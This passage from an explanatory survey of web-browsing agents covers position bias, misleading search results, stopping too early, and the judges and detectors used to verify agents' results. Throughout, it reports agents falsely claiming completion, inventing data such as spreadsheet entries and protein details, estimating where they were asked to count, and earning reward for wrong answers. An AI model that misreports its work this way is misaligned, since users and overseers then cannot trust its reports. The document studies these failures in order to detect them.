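P(j) is the probability that the agent picks product j, and Uⱼ is the sum of the effects of the product's features and position. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the top row adds 1.224 to Uⱼ, and moving it to the second column adds another 0.557. Together, these moves multiply exp(Uⱼ) by about 5.9. With eight otherwise identical products, the agent would pick the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time.

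All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Sellers could still profit from advertising, because in a real shop it also buys a higher position.

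An option's position matters most when the request leaves the choice open. If the user specified a budget, colour or brand and only one product matched, the models in Allouah and colleagues' main experiment almost always found it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that a shopping agent chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when it had little other information to base the choice on. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between software tools with equally neutral descriptions. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, whereas Claude picked it in 21%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people choosing songs from a list of 48 preferred certain positions more strongly than AI agents did.

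Telling an agent to ignore position barely helped in Allouah and colleagues' tests. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made the agent much more sensitive to price, although position still had some effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that a similar instruction, in a test with Amazon sellers, raised the rate at which GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. This small model still missed the lowest price in three cases out of ten. When a request depends on a number, comparing the values with ordinary code is safer than relying on the model's impression of the page.

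### One false article at the top

On the open web, a result can match the request and still be false. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested whether agents would notice. Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some of them unreliable by design. Because the facts were invented, a model could not have learned them in training. Shah and Ozgur also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts.

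That left 587 questions. An agent could search, read articles and search again for up to 100 rounds. It then gave an answer, a confidence from 0% to 100% and an explanation. Each model attempted every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with a false article at the top of the first set of search results. The false article contradicted the correct answer with details such as invented statistics or studies. The accurate articles were still available, and several supported each true claim.

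| Model | Correct, normal results (%) | Correct, false article on top (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly under either condition.

The agents rarely responded to the conflict by searching more. GPT-5 made about six and a half tool calls per question with or without the false article. Its stated confidence also remained far too high. When answers were grouped by similar confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 30 percentage points to 64 with the false article. If GPT-5 was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 82%, while it answered only 18% of the questions correctly. People given a small sample of the questions scored 98% under normal conditions and 93% with the false article, so the evidence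 was enough for a careful reader.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it only compares runs with a false article at the top to runs with no added article. A convincing false article in fifth place might have caused much of the same drop. The agents also weren't told to compare sources, and every altered run contained an article written to deceive them, so the drop doesn't show how often ordinary searches mislead an agent. The models were released between 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

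Whether rank or content was to blame, an agent should confirm an important claim in a second source that doesn't just repeat the first, and search further if the two disagree. For a fare, the best second source is the airline's booking page.

### Searching to confirm a guess

Agents can also go wrong before they see any results, by deciding on an answer and then searching for support. Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this habit in *LiveBrowseComp* using BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that should require long web searches. Without web access, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore depend a good deal on memory.

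The researchers then had six models search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers. The models scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when they could not search. Fan and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results drew the models away from correct answers they already knew. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model also loses the point if it finds no support and declines to answer, which would often be the better outcome for a user.

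In more than half of the search queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search did return a document supporting the right answer, the four models in this analysis used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Tang and colleagues give an example of this leading to a wrong answer. The question described a drug for sore throats and asked for its target, a protein 604 amino acids long. A model without search named the right protein. A model with search guessed a different one because of its link to pain, then found that this protein has about 1,956 amino acids. It kept its guess and invented a 604-amino-acid version of the protein. Search still helped overall in their tests, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score from 19% to 46% and GPT-5.1's from 13% to 22%.

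To test how well models search when they can't rely on memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without the web, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With it, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 percentage points lower than their scores on BrowseComp. The highest scorer, GPT-5.4, scored 72.1% on BrowseComp. The new questions were probably no harder to research, since people solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. On *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), another benchmark built on recent facts, leading models also scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

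Current fares are recent facts of this kind. A model's training data may show which airlines fly from Dublin to Athens and roughly what they charge, but it can't supply the current price for 30 December. If the model searches for one of those airlines and finds a fare, it may miss a cheaper fare on another airline. A search by route and date avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a guess about the airline.

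### When to trust the ranking

For a simple question, the top results are often good enough. Huang and colleagues tested a basic system that answered from the short extracts in Google search results. It was right on 95% and 100% of the information requests in two older collections of web tasks, but on only 14% of their own tasks, which needed several pages. Trusting the order is also reasonable when the site has sorted by exactly what the user asked for and the filters are visibly active. If every result meets the conditions and the user has no further preference, it hardly matters that the agent favours the top row.

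Opening every result would be slow, because visiting a product page and returning to the list takes at least two actions. At Agent-E's pace in 2024, checking ten results would nearly double the length of an average run. Filters save time by removing most of the unsuitable results before the agent opens anything. On a flight site, the list often shows the airports, times and stops, so the agent may need to open only the flight it intends to report.

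More steps don't guarantee a better choice. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested models on 662 shopping tasks where the initial request left out some of the user's requirements. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34 tool calls per task and chose correctly in 57.1% of tasks. Kimi K2.6 averaged 38 calls and was correct in 46.4%, and GPT-5.4 averaged 25 and was correct in 47.0%. An agent gains more from checking a few well-chosen candidates against the whole request than from opening many pages without knowing what would rule each one out.

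## Deciding whether the answer is complete

A user asks an agent to find a flight from Dublin to Athens and analyze the price graph. Once the agent has found the right flight, it still has to decide whether it has finished, and the flight result contains no sign that the analysis is missing. Stopping at this point is usually called premature termination. Everything in the answer may be correct, so the user has little reason to look for what is missing.

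### Three ways to stop too soon

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran web agents on live sites and described three ways an agent can stop too early. Any of them could lead an agent to report a fare but leave out the price graph.

- The agent shrinks the task. In its reasoning, "reach the page and fill in the form" becomes "reach the page". Likewise, "find a flight and analyse the price graph" could become "find a flight", which the agent then does in full.
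- The agent mistakes a plan for an action. It writes that it will open the price graph, but its click misses. A few steps later it reads its own note and concludes that it has already seen the graph. WebVoyager's agent would be prone to this, since it keeps all its earlier thoughts but only the last three pages.
- The agent lowers its standard when the path gets hard. If the graph won't load, it may decide that a general remark about holiday fares is analysis enough.

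One run seems to combine the first and the last. The agent had to track a customer's rebate on the site of Menards, an American hardware chain. After some trouble with the site, it reached the "Track Your Rebate" page, left the form empty and declared the task finished, saying it had guided the user to the right section.

The page where a run ends is often a poor guide to whether the agent completed all the earlier steps. Pan and colleagues marked the steps that every route through a task must include, such as applying a particular filter. In only 46 of their 104 test tasks, reaching the last of these steps was enough to show that the whole task was complete.

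### Training an agent to finish

Requests for several facts from several pages give an agent the most chances to stop early. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) presents Parallel WebBench, a benchmark of such requests. It has 1,679 records, each with a starting page, a question, a verified answer and the path to that answer. People checked 350 of them by hand, and software rebuilt the other 1,329 from older collections.

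The researchers used this material to train WebExplorer-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a high score. They then tested it on 150 tasks it had not seen, with up to 16 rounds of searching and browsing. They measured how often the agent gave a final answer at all, how often that answer was entirely correct, and how much of it was correct. The last measure, F1, combines two others:

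precision = correct items in the answer / all items in the answer

recall = correct items in the answer / all items that belong in it

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user asks for the lowest fare in each of the next eight weeks, and the agent lists five fares, four of them right. Its precision is 0.8 (4/5), its recall is 0.5 (4/8), and its F1 is 0.62. Another agent that lists all eight correct fares and ten wrong ones has a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1.0, but the same F1. F1 therefore doesn't show whether an agent left out correct items or added wrong ones. The trained models did both, with a precision of 0.41 to 0.44 and a recall of 0.51 to 0.53.

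The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Gave a final answer (%) | Entirely correct (%) | F1 | Final answers not entirely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer-8B, before training | 50.7 | 22.0 | 0.2489 | 57 |
| Trained on human-checked tasks | 88.7 | 31.3 | 0.4414 | 65 |
| Trained mostly on synthetic tasks | 96.0 | 33.3 | 0.4529 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same tools, no extra training | 99.3 | 28.0 | 0.3949 | 72 |

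Training made the model more capable but its final answers less trustworthy. Before training, it gave 76 answers in 150 runs, and 43 were wrong or incomplete. It gave no answer in the other 74 runs, which is unhelpful but hard to mistake for success. After training mostly on synthetic tasks, it gave 144 answers, and 94 were wrong or incomplete. Not all of the 94 were oblivious failures, because some marked missing facts as "not found".

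The scoring used in training helps explain this, because it did little to encourage further searching. An answer could earn up to 1 point for correctness, 0.3 for its format and 0.5 for productive use of the tools. A completely wrong answer about rewards in a video game still earned 0.8. Asked to list the Angry Birds animated series of 2022 to 2024, the agent found two of the seven and earned 1.58 out of 1.8, because the loose matching rated the answer 0.78 for correctness.

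The overall accuracy also overstates how well the trained model performs. The model answered 43% of the synthetic test tasks correctly but only 14% of the 50 human-checked ones, which are probably closer to what a user would ask. GPT-4.1-mini judged all the answers, and its verdicts matched human verdicts in 48 of 50 sampled cases, so judging errors can't account for a gap this wide.

### What the failed runs looked like

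The researchers looked for three patterns in the failed runs, and a run can show more than one. The table compares the original model with the one trained mostly on synthetic tasks.

| Pattern | How it shows in the trace | Before training (117 failures) | After training (100 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | At least five searches in a row use much the same words and bring back nothing new | 36 | 25 |
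| Early stop | The agent answers before using half its rounds, with less than 60% of the required items | 16 | 39 |
| Facts lost in writing | The agent retrieved at least 80% of the facts, but its answer has an F1 below 0.6 | 8 | 18 |

A search loop often starts when a page states a fact in different words from the question. In one task, an agent had to find people's editorial roles at VLDB, a publisher of database research, from 2010 to 2015. It found several of these roles early on but kept searching for the exact phrase "VLDB Journal editorial board", and finally reported "not found" for all six years.

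The third pattern is harder to spot because the agent did its research properly. One agent, asked to list the submission deadlines for eight tracks of a software engineering conference, found different dates for different tracks but wrote "October 21, 2001" for all eight. Its F1 was 0.529 because that date was right for three of them. An agent that reads fares for eight weeks from a price graph could make the same mistake by repeating one fare eight times.

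Early stops more than doubled after training, from 16 to 39. The researchers link this to the scoring, but the trained model also answered far more often, which gave it more chances to stop early. As a share of wrong or incomplete answers, early stops rose only from 37% (16 of 43) to 41% (39 of 94). Training seems mainly to have taught the model to answer, with little effect on how likely it was to answer too soon.

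Allowing more rounds or more text did little to help. The trained models typically used seven or eight of their 16 rounds, and only 6 to 12 of 150 runs reached the limit. Quadrupling the amount of text the best-trained model could take in raised the share of its runs that ended in a final answer to 99.3%, but lowered its F1 to 0.4313. The researchers suggest rewarding tool use only when the answer is at least partly correct, and assigning each year or item to a separate agent. Using separate agents would also make a gap easier to see, because one of them would return nothing.

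### Missing parts and false facts

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) separates two kinds of incomplete answer. In "information not found", usually a self-aware failure, the agent says that it could not retrieve something. In "partial missing", usually an oblivious failure, the answer contains fewer items or steps than the task requires. For example, when asked for details of Nobel Prize winners from 2004 to 2024, ChatGPT Search covered only 2004 to 2014.

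The match isn't exact, because an agent's explanation can be false. Hugging Face's open research agent apologised for not completing a request, saying it had no tools for searching the web. It did have a search tool but had failed to call it properly. A user who reads such an apology learns that the request failed, but not that another attempt might succeed.

The researchers labelled errors in answers to 30 tasks, collected from five systems and from people between April and June 2025. None of the human answers left anything out. People more often broke a stated condition. One, for example, listed the University of Waterloo, which is in Canada, as an American university. People fully solved 54% of the tasks, while the best system, OpenAI Deep Research, solved 28% of a larger set. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, solved 10%. Systems not built for long research tended to stop early, which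 the researchers describe as a degree of laziness.

The tools an agent uses also affect how its answers go wrong. *VeriWeb* (2025) tested agents on 302 research tasks and used GPT-5 to classify the faults in their answers. Two models were tested with both a plain search tool and a browser. The table shows the two largest categories as shares of all faults found.

| Model and tool | False information (%) | Incomplete result (%) |
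|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, search engine | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5, browser | 17 | 55 |
| o3, search engine | 62 | 31 |
| o3, browser | 50 | 39 |

Both models left out more and invented less when they used a browser. Incompleteness was the more common fault for all of the ten browser agents except o3. A browser agent may need several clicks for each fact, so it has probably gathered fewer facts by the time it decides to stop. On the Dublin to Athens request, a search-engine agent would therefore probably give a wrong fare more often, and a browser agent would more often leave out the price graph. The categories don't show how often the agents admitted that something was missing.

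### Counting runners

TidBITS's *Can Agentic Web Browsers Count?* tested five browsers with built-in AI, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas was then the newest, on an everyday task. A running club needed to know how many people aged 18 or under had registered for three track meets. The registration lists gave every runner's age. The writer could get the numbers in about five minutes by downloading the lists and sorting them.

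| Source of the count | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 197 | 221 | 173 |
| ChatGPT Atlas, first attempt | 198 | 223 | 173 |
| Comet, research mode | 340 | 189 | 208 |
| Dia, all three lists at once | 104 | 73 | 29 |
| Copilot in Edge, whole task | 154 | 174 | 144 |
| Leo in Brave, one list at a time | 248 | 268 | 78 |

Copilot's visible reasoning showed that it was estimating from an assumed percentage of minors instead of counting. This is a shrunken task of the kind Pan and colleagues describe, and the result looks just like a count.

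On a second attempt, Atlas also had to create a spreadsheet and draft an email. After 19 minutes, the email contained the three correct numbers. But in the spreadsheet, Atlas had replaced many of the March runners with invented people, so the sheet showed 196 minors instead of 173. A reader who checked only the email would have judged the whole job correct.

Checking totals would have exposed some of these errors. The January list had 260 runners of all ages, so Comet's count of 340 minors was impossible. Atlas's spreadsheet had four more March runners than the real list. Copilot's figures would have passed both checks because they were plausible. Dia did better when it counted one list at a time, getting two of the three right and missing the third by one.

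### Gates on stopping

A developer can add a check between the agent's decision to finish and the actual end of the run. The easiest check is to ask a language model whether the task is complete. Pan and colleagues tried this on 130 tasks with GPT-4 as both agent and judge. With the judge, the agent reached 42.1% of the required steps, down from 46.9% without it, and completed 13.8% of the tasks, down from 16.9%. These drops are small for 130 tasks, but the researchers partly attribute them to overconfidence about completion. When the judge also had criteria derived from human annotations, the agent reached 52.3% of the required steps but completed only 12.3% of the tasks.

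*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) adds a stricter completion check for agents that operate desktop software. When the agent claims to be done, an auditor checks the result itself, such as the cells of a spreadsheet or a file on the disk, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of three AI conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019, 21 cells in all. It claimed to be done after 8 cells. The auditor rejected the claim and accepted only when all 21 were filled. An agent without this check left many cells blank, pasted a search query into another, and ran out of steps.

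Wu and colleagues tested the final check on 354 runs by Qwen3.5-27B and compared it with a check that used only screenshots. The fuller check accepted 81% of the successful runs, up from 67%, and its F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.76. These figures imply a precision of about 0.72, no better than with screenshots alone, so more than a quarter of the runs it accepted had failed. The main benefit was that it rejected fewer successful runs, which saves work but doesn't make a completion report more believable.

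The complete system, which also has a planner, a memory and special tools, raised the same model's success rate on desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%. On web tasks it reached 52.3%, compared with 51.7% for the best competing system using that model. The advantage may be smaller on web tasks because less evidence is available. A program can read the cells of a spreadsheet, but a website often provides only an address and the visible page.

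A gate also needs an expected number of items. Sometimes the request sets this number, as with 21 conference cities, and sometimes the site states it, as in "34 results." "List all the museums with free entry" comes with no total, so a gate can't confirm that the list is complete. *Mind2Web 2* avoids "list all" in its tasks unless a fixed source can settle the answer.

A final test that an agent writes for itself may not stop wrong answers. In *Finding the Right Fit*, an October 2026 comparison of agent harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and handles errors), many failures came at the end of a run, when the agent took its own check as proof that the task was done. The tasks covered general terminal use, professional workflows and hard command-line jobs, but not web browsing. The results suggest that such checks fail because nothing visibly goes wrong when an agent misses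 a requirement that its own test doesn't cover. In a sample of 192 moments when something did visibly go wrong, the models usually diagnosed the problem or made a targeted repair, and this worked in 116 of 133 cases.

One of the harnesses prompts the agent to re-check all requirements before it finishes. The researchers compared six of its runs with runs of the same model, Kimi K3, on the same tasks in another harness, and this prompt did not decide the outcome in any of them. Six pairs are too few to dismiss the idea. For the flight request, the gate could have the agent list the fares it read from the price graph and the dates they cover.

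### Searching without end

A gate that is too strict can keep an agent searching for something it will never find. In the TidBITS test, Comet spent nearly an hour on one attempt. It got sidetracked by the runners' team affiliations, copied the spreadsheet Atlas had made, and drafted an email without the results, telling the writer to add the data.

Extra effort sometimes improves results. In *Mind2Web 2*, Grok's faster search product took under three minutes per task and averaged 0.40 out of 1 for partial completion, while its slower one took almost six minutes and averaged 0.52. But longer answers were not better. Gemini's reports averaged 3,357 words and scored 0.45, whereas OpenAI Deep Research scored 0.54 with 559 words. On Parallel WebBench, raising the limit from 8 to 16 rounds increased one trained model's accuracy from 28.0% to 33.3% but lowered another's from 36.0% to 30.7%.

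The length of a run is a poor basis for a stopping rule. In *Finding the Right Fit*, solved tasks took more model calls than failed ones in 17 of 20 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 4, but in only 1 of 21 on a benchmark of professional workflows.

A better sign is whether the latest steps have produced anything new. Ordinary code can detect a search loop by comparing the queries and the pages they return. The OpenHands harness ends a run when the agent keeps repeating an identical failed action. It cut off 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero. In one of the 55, Kimi K3 had worked out a complete design but kept sending an edit command with a part missing, and the harness stopped it before it had written any code. The same design succeeded in two other harnesses. Before ending a run, the software should tell the agent what is wrong with the repeated action. For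 a search loop, it could tell the agent to reread what it has already found, which would have helped with the VLDB question.

If the agent still makes no progress, it should return what it has. Stopping early without a warning is usually worse than searching endlessly, because the user can see an endless search happening, even though it wastes time and money. It therefore makes sense to allow an extra check or two before the agent finishes, and to set a firm limit on the total number of checks.

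### Labelling a partial answer

A useful partial answer lists which parts of the request are done and which are not. For the flight request, it could read: "The cheapest one-way flight I found for 30 December costs €240, via Frankfurt. The price graph did not load in two attempts, so I have not analysed fares for the next two months." The traveller can use the fare and open the graph separately. "Task partially completed" would also be true, but the traveller would have to work out what was missing.

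The label should distinguish something the agent looked for and couldn't find from something it never looked for. "Not found" suggests that the agent searched, so if it ran out of steps before reaching the last three of eight weeks, it should mark them "not checked". Developers who require answers in a fixed format should provide a separate value for each case, because an agent with only one empty value will use it for both. Estimates also need their own label, so that readers don't mistake a figure like Copilot's for a count.

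The warning belongs beside the item it concerns, because a user may copy a table without the note three paragraphs below it. For lists, the clearest label is a count, such as "5 of 8 weeks". When the total is unknown, the agent can name the pages it searched and avoid calling the list complete.

The agent can give software the same information in its completion report. If the report allows only success or failure, an agent that found the flight but not the price graph can't describe its result accurately. If the report also has a value for partial results and a field for the unmet conditions, the surrounding program can start a second run for the price graph alone.

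## Verifying the result without relying on the agent's account

Even a clear label on a partial answer is the agent's own account of the run. If the agent misread the date on the results page, the label will repeat the mistake. Someone has to check the answer against evidence the agent didn't write. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
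| Inspecting the backend state | Access to the site's records, and a rule for what they should contain | Requests that change no record, and valid results that the rule doesn't allow for |
| LLM judge | A record of the run, preferably with screenshots | Failures that look like successes |
| Trained detector | Many labelled runs of the same kind | Tasks unlike those in its training data |
| Human reviewer | Time, the original request and evidence that is easy to search | Small errors in a long run that looks reasonable |

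### Checking the site's records

For a purchase, a booking or a changed setting, the backend state is the best evidence, because the agent's message can't alter it. A company that runs both the agent and the website can query its own database, but a customer can usually check only the orders page. Neither check helps with the Dublin to Athens request, which leaves no record to inspect.

The program that inspects the records can also be wrong. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes a test in which two graders scored runs by ten web agents. One was code that checked the log of requests the site had received. The other was an LLM judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which saw the same log plus screenshots and a scoring guide. People then reviewed a sample of the runs that only one grader had passed. They agreed with the judge on 34 of the 36 runs that only the judge had passed, and with the code on 19 of the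 24 that only the code had passed. So when the graders disagreed, it was usually because one of them had rejected a good run.

AgentRewardBench reports a similar weakness in a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs from five benchmarks. Human experts judged that 83.8% of the runs accepted by the benchmarks' own rules had succeeded. But the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful.

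### False success in customer service

Advani's June 2026 study directly tests whether an evaluator can spot a false claim of completion. Its agents looked up and changed records using software tools, not a browser, so its rates may not apply to web agents.

Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. In one run described in *GAUGE* (2026), a customer wanted to change all pending t-shirt orders to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent reported that both changes were complete, but it had left one of the orders unchanged. The simulated customer left satisfied, and a human panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

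Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models and sorted the 1,730 failures by their closing messages. The percentages in the table are shares of the failures.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (%) | Honest failure (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 |
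| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 44 | 21 |

Most runs succeeded, so the share of completion reports that were false is much lower than these percentages. If every successful run ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of all such claims were false. The figure was 11% for airlines, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. The models also differed widely, with false success making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to give reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

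In telecom, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But telecom was the only domain with such a customer, had only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in many ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that independent checking caused the low rate. Advani presents this explanation only as a hypothesis.

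The second data set comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to handle tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, and automatic tests check what it changed. Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail". From the other two, Advani kept the failed runs in which the agent had written either word. In 1,425 of these 1,879 failures (75.8%), the agent had written "success". These two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success reports were false. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

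Unlike the AppWorld labels, the tau2-bench labels depend on the wording of the agent's closing message. Advani searched each message for phrases that claim success, such as "successfully", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". Messages with only claims counted as false success, and messages with only admissions counted as honest failure. A manual check of 200 labels, half from each class, agreed with 91.5% of them. GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched the human labels in only 83.5% of cases.

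### Judges against word counts

Advani then had five models judge a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. The score was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.0. The best score under any prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the expected actions and the scoring criteria raised its score only from 0.58 to 0.63.

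Confident language seems to have misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs where the agent claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs where it admitted failure, whatever the real outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because every judge scored 0.61 or below even with all of the agent's messages hidden.

Much simpler programs did better. They counted the words and two-word phrases in a run, gave more weight to those that appear in few runs, and learned from labelled examples which terms go with false success. On tasks that were not in the training data, the main version scored 0.83. For AppWorld, it counted app calls instead of words and scored 0.95. A typical warning sign was a run that repeatedly looked up payment records, changed nothing and then reported success.

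These detectors had an advantage over the judges because they were trained on hundreds of labelled runs from the same domains. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, they averaged only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest detector back up to 0.79 to 0.83.

The tau2-bench detector seems to have learned more than the phrases on which the labels were based. Removing the 30 most informative phrases hardly changed its score, and a version that wasn't given the closing message did almost as well as one given only that message.

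The AppWorld comparison contains only failed runs, so it is less useful than its scores make it look. The detector's 0.95 measures how well it separates failures marked "success" from failures marked "fail", which anyone could do by reading the status field. The best judge's 0.54 doesn't show that it judged badly, because a perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed its task, would say no every time and score 0.5.

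Advani's estimate of how much reviewing a detector saves has a similar problem. If people review the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the detector ranks as most suspicious, they catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they review are false alarms. With the best judge, they catch 13%. However, the published figures are consistent only if false successes made up about half of the runs used to test the judge, compared with 7% of those used to test the detector. When half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch only about a fifth of them. AUROC doesn't depend on this proportion, so the fairer comparison is the detector's AUROC of 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

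A detector of this kind suits a company whose agents handle thousands of similar requests, but it is no use to a traveller with a single flight search. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge, so it can screen every run and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

### Judges that look at the pages

The case for LLM judges rests largely on WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built to score Online-Mind2Web. It works in three steps:

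1. A model lists the key points that the request states explicitly, without adding any of its own.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only those rated 3 or higher go forward.
3. It compares the key points with the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then returns "success" or "failure".

Xue and colleagues write the evaluation like this:

O = Evaluator(T, A, I)

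T stands for the task, A for the agent's actions, I for the screenshots and O for the verdict. The instructions are strict enough that if a user wants something between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0–$200, the run fails.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of runs by six agents. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge reached 78.7% with the same model, and a judge given only the last screenshot reached 79.5%. Because most runs failed, marking every run as a failure would have matched the human verdicts 61% of the time.

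Agreement rates also don't show how often a judge accepts a failure, the mistake that matters most here. People found that OpenAI's Operator failed 116 of the 300 tasks. The published rates imply that WebJudge accepted 20 of those failures (17%) when it ran on o4-mini and about 43 (37%) when it ran on GPT-4o.

The formula doesn't include the agent's final message. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents don't provide one, and because false statements in these messages had misled earlier judges. As a result, WebJudge can't catch an agent that reaches the right page and misreports it. Given a screenshot of the open price graph, it could also pass the Dublin to Athens run described at the start, even though the answer gave no fares. Someone still has to compare the message with the page to catch these failures.

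### Sending failed runs back

A judge can also improve results while the user waits. *Multimodal Auto Validation For Self-Refinement in Web Agents* tested the validator for Agent-E with three kinds of evidence: the planner's text log, screenshots, and screenshots with the final answer. The table compares the validator's verdicts with those of human reviewers. The last column comes from a separate experiment on 322 WebVoyager tasks, in which the agent retried runs the validator rejected.

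| Evidence | Verdicts that matched the reviewers' (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Successes rejected (%) | Success rate with retries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text log | 84 | 30 | 11 | 79.8 |
| Screenshots | 70 | 17 | 33 | 81.2 |
| Screenshots and final answer | 83 | 20 | 16 | 79.4 |

Without a validator, Agent-E succeeded on 76.2% of these tasks. The best version with a validator succeeded on 81.24%, or about 16 more tasks. Two separate sets of 322 runs could differ by that much by chance, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

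The version with the best success rate had the least accurate verdicts. One likely reason is that rejecting a good answer leads to another attempt, while accepting a bad one ends the run before the agent can correct it. A strict validator is therefore better suited to a flight search, which an agent can repeat safely, than to a purchase.

The text log overstated the agent's success on sites with complicated controls, because it recorded the planner's assumption that a filter had worked. On Google Flights, the agent succeeded on 85.7% of tasks when the validator was given screenshots and 61.9% when it was given the log. With about 21 tasks per site, those rates correspond to 18 and 13 successes.

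### Why the judges' results differ

Differences in test difficulty partly explain why one judge agrees with people 86% of the time while others barely beat chance. Many runs on Online-Mind2Web fail visibly, for example when the agent keeps repeating the same steps, and a judge's rejection of these runs counts towards its score. Of the failed runs, Advani's main score includes only those that ended in a claim of success, which are the hardest to recognise.

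The human labels used to check a judge can also be wrong. For Online-Mind2Web, people labelled the runs from the same screenshots and actions that WebJudge receives. If a site displayed a confirmation but saved nothing, both could accept the run, and this would count as agreement. Checking the database, as tau2-bench does, would reveal the mistake.

Screenshots probably help because they show what a page contained, not just the agent's account of it. The Agent-E validator accepted fewer failures with screenshots than with the log. Key points may also help because they are specific to each request, while the checklist in Advani's study had the same five questions for every run. But key points are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even the expected actions helped the judges in that study so little.

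The judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do better. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares judges using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On two sets of runs, its own verifier scored 0.64 and 0.58, WebJudge 0.44 and 0.26, and WebVoyager's judge 0.31 and 0.13. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT 5.6-Terra judged 80 desktop tasks against a detailed list of requirements. It wrongly failed five tasks and accepted none of the 60 that people had failed, though its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 6%. *EVIDENT* (November 2026) asks judges to decide separately whether an agent completed its task and whether the evidence supports its claims. Three judges matched human labels in 88% to 92% of cases, and did so least often on tasks that depend on icons, images and layout.

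Better agents may cancel out some of this progress. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that judges wrongly accepted more failures from stronger web agents than from weaker ones, apparently because the stronger agents' failures look more convincing. Averaged over 14 judges, the false acceptance rate was 12.4% on tasks no other agent had solved and at least 23% on tasks another agent had solved, although part of this difference reflects the mix of tasks. Developers who upgrade an agent should therefore retest the judge.

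Judges also tend to miss the kinds of error described earlier. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts false acceptances into three groups: a screen that merely resembles the right one, a partly done task, and a missed condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date.

### Judges that investigate for themselves

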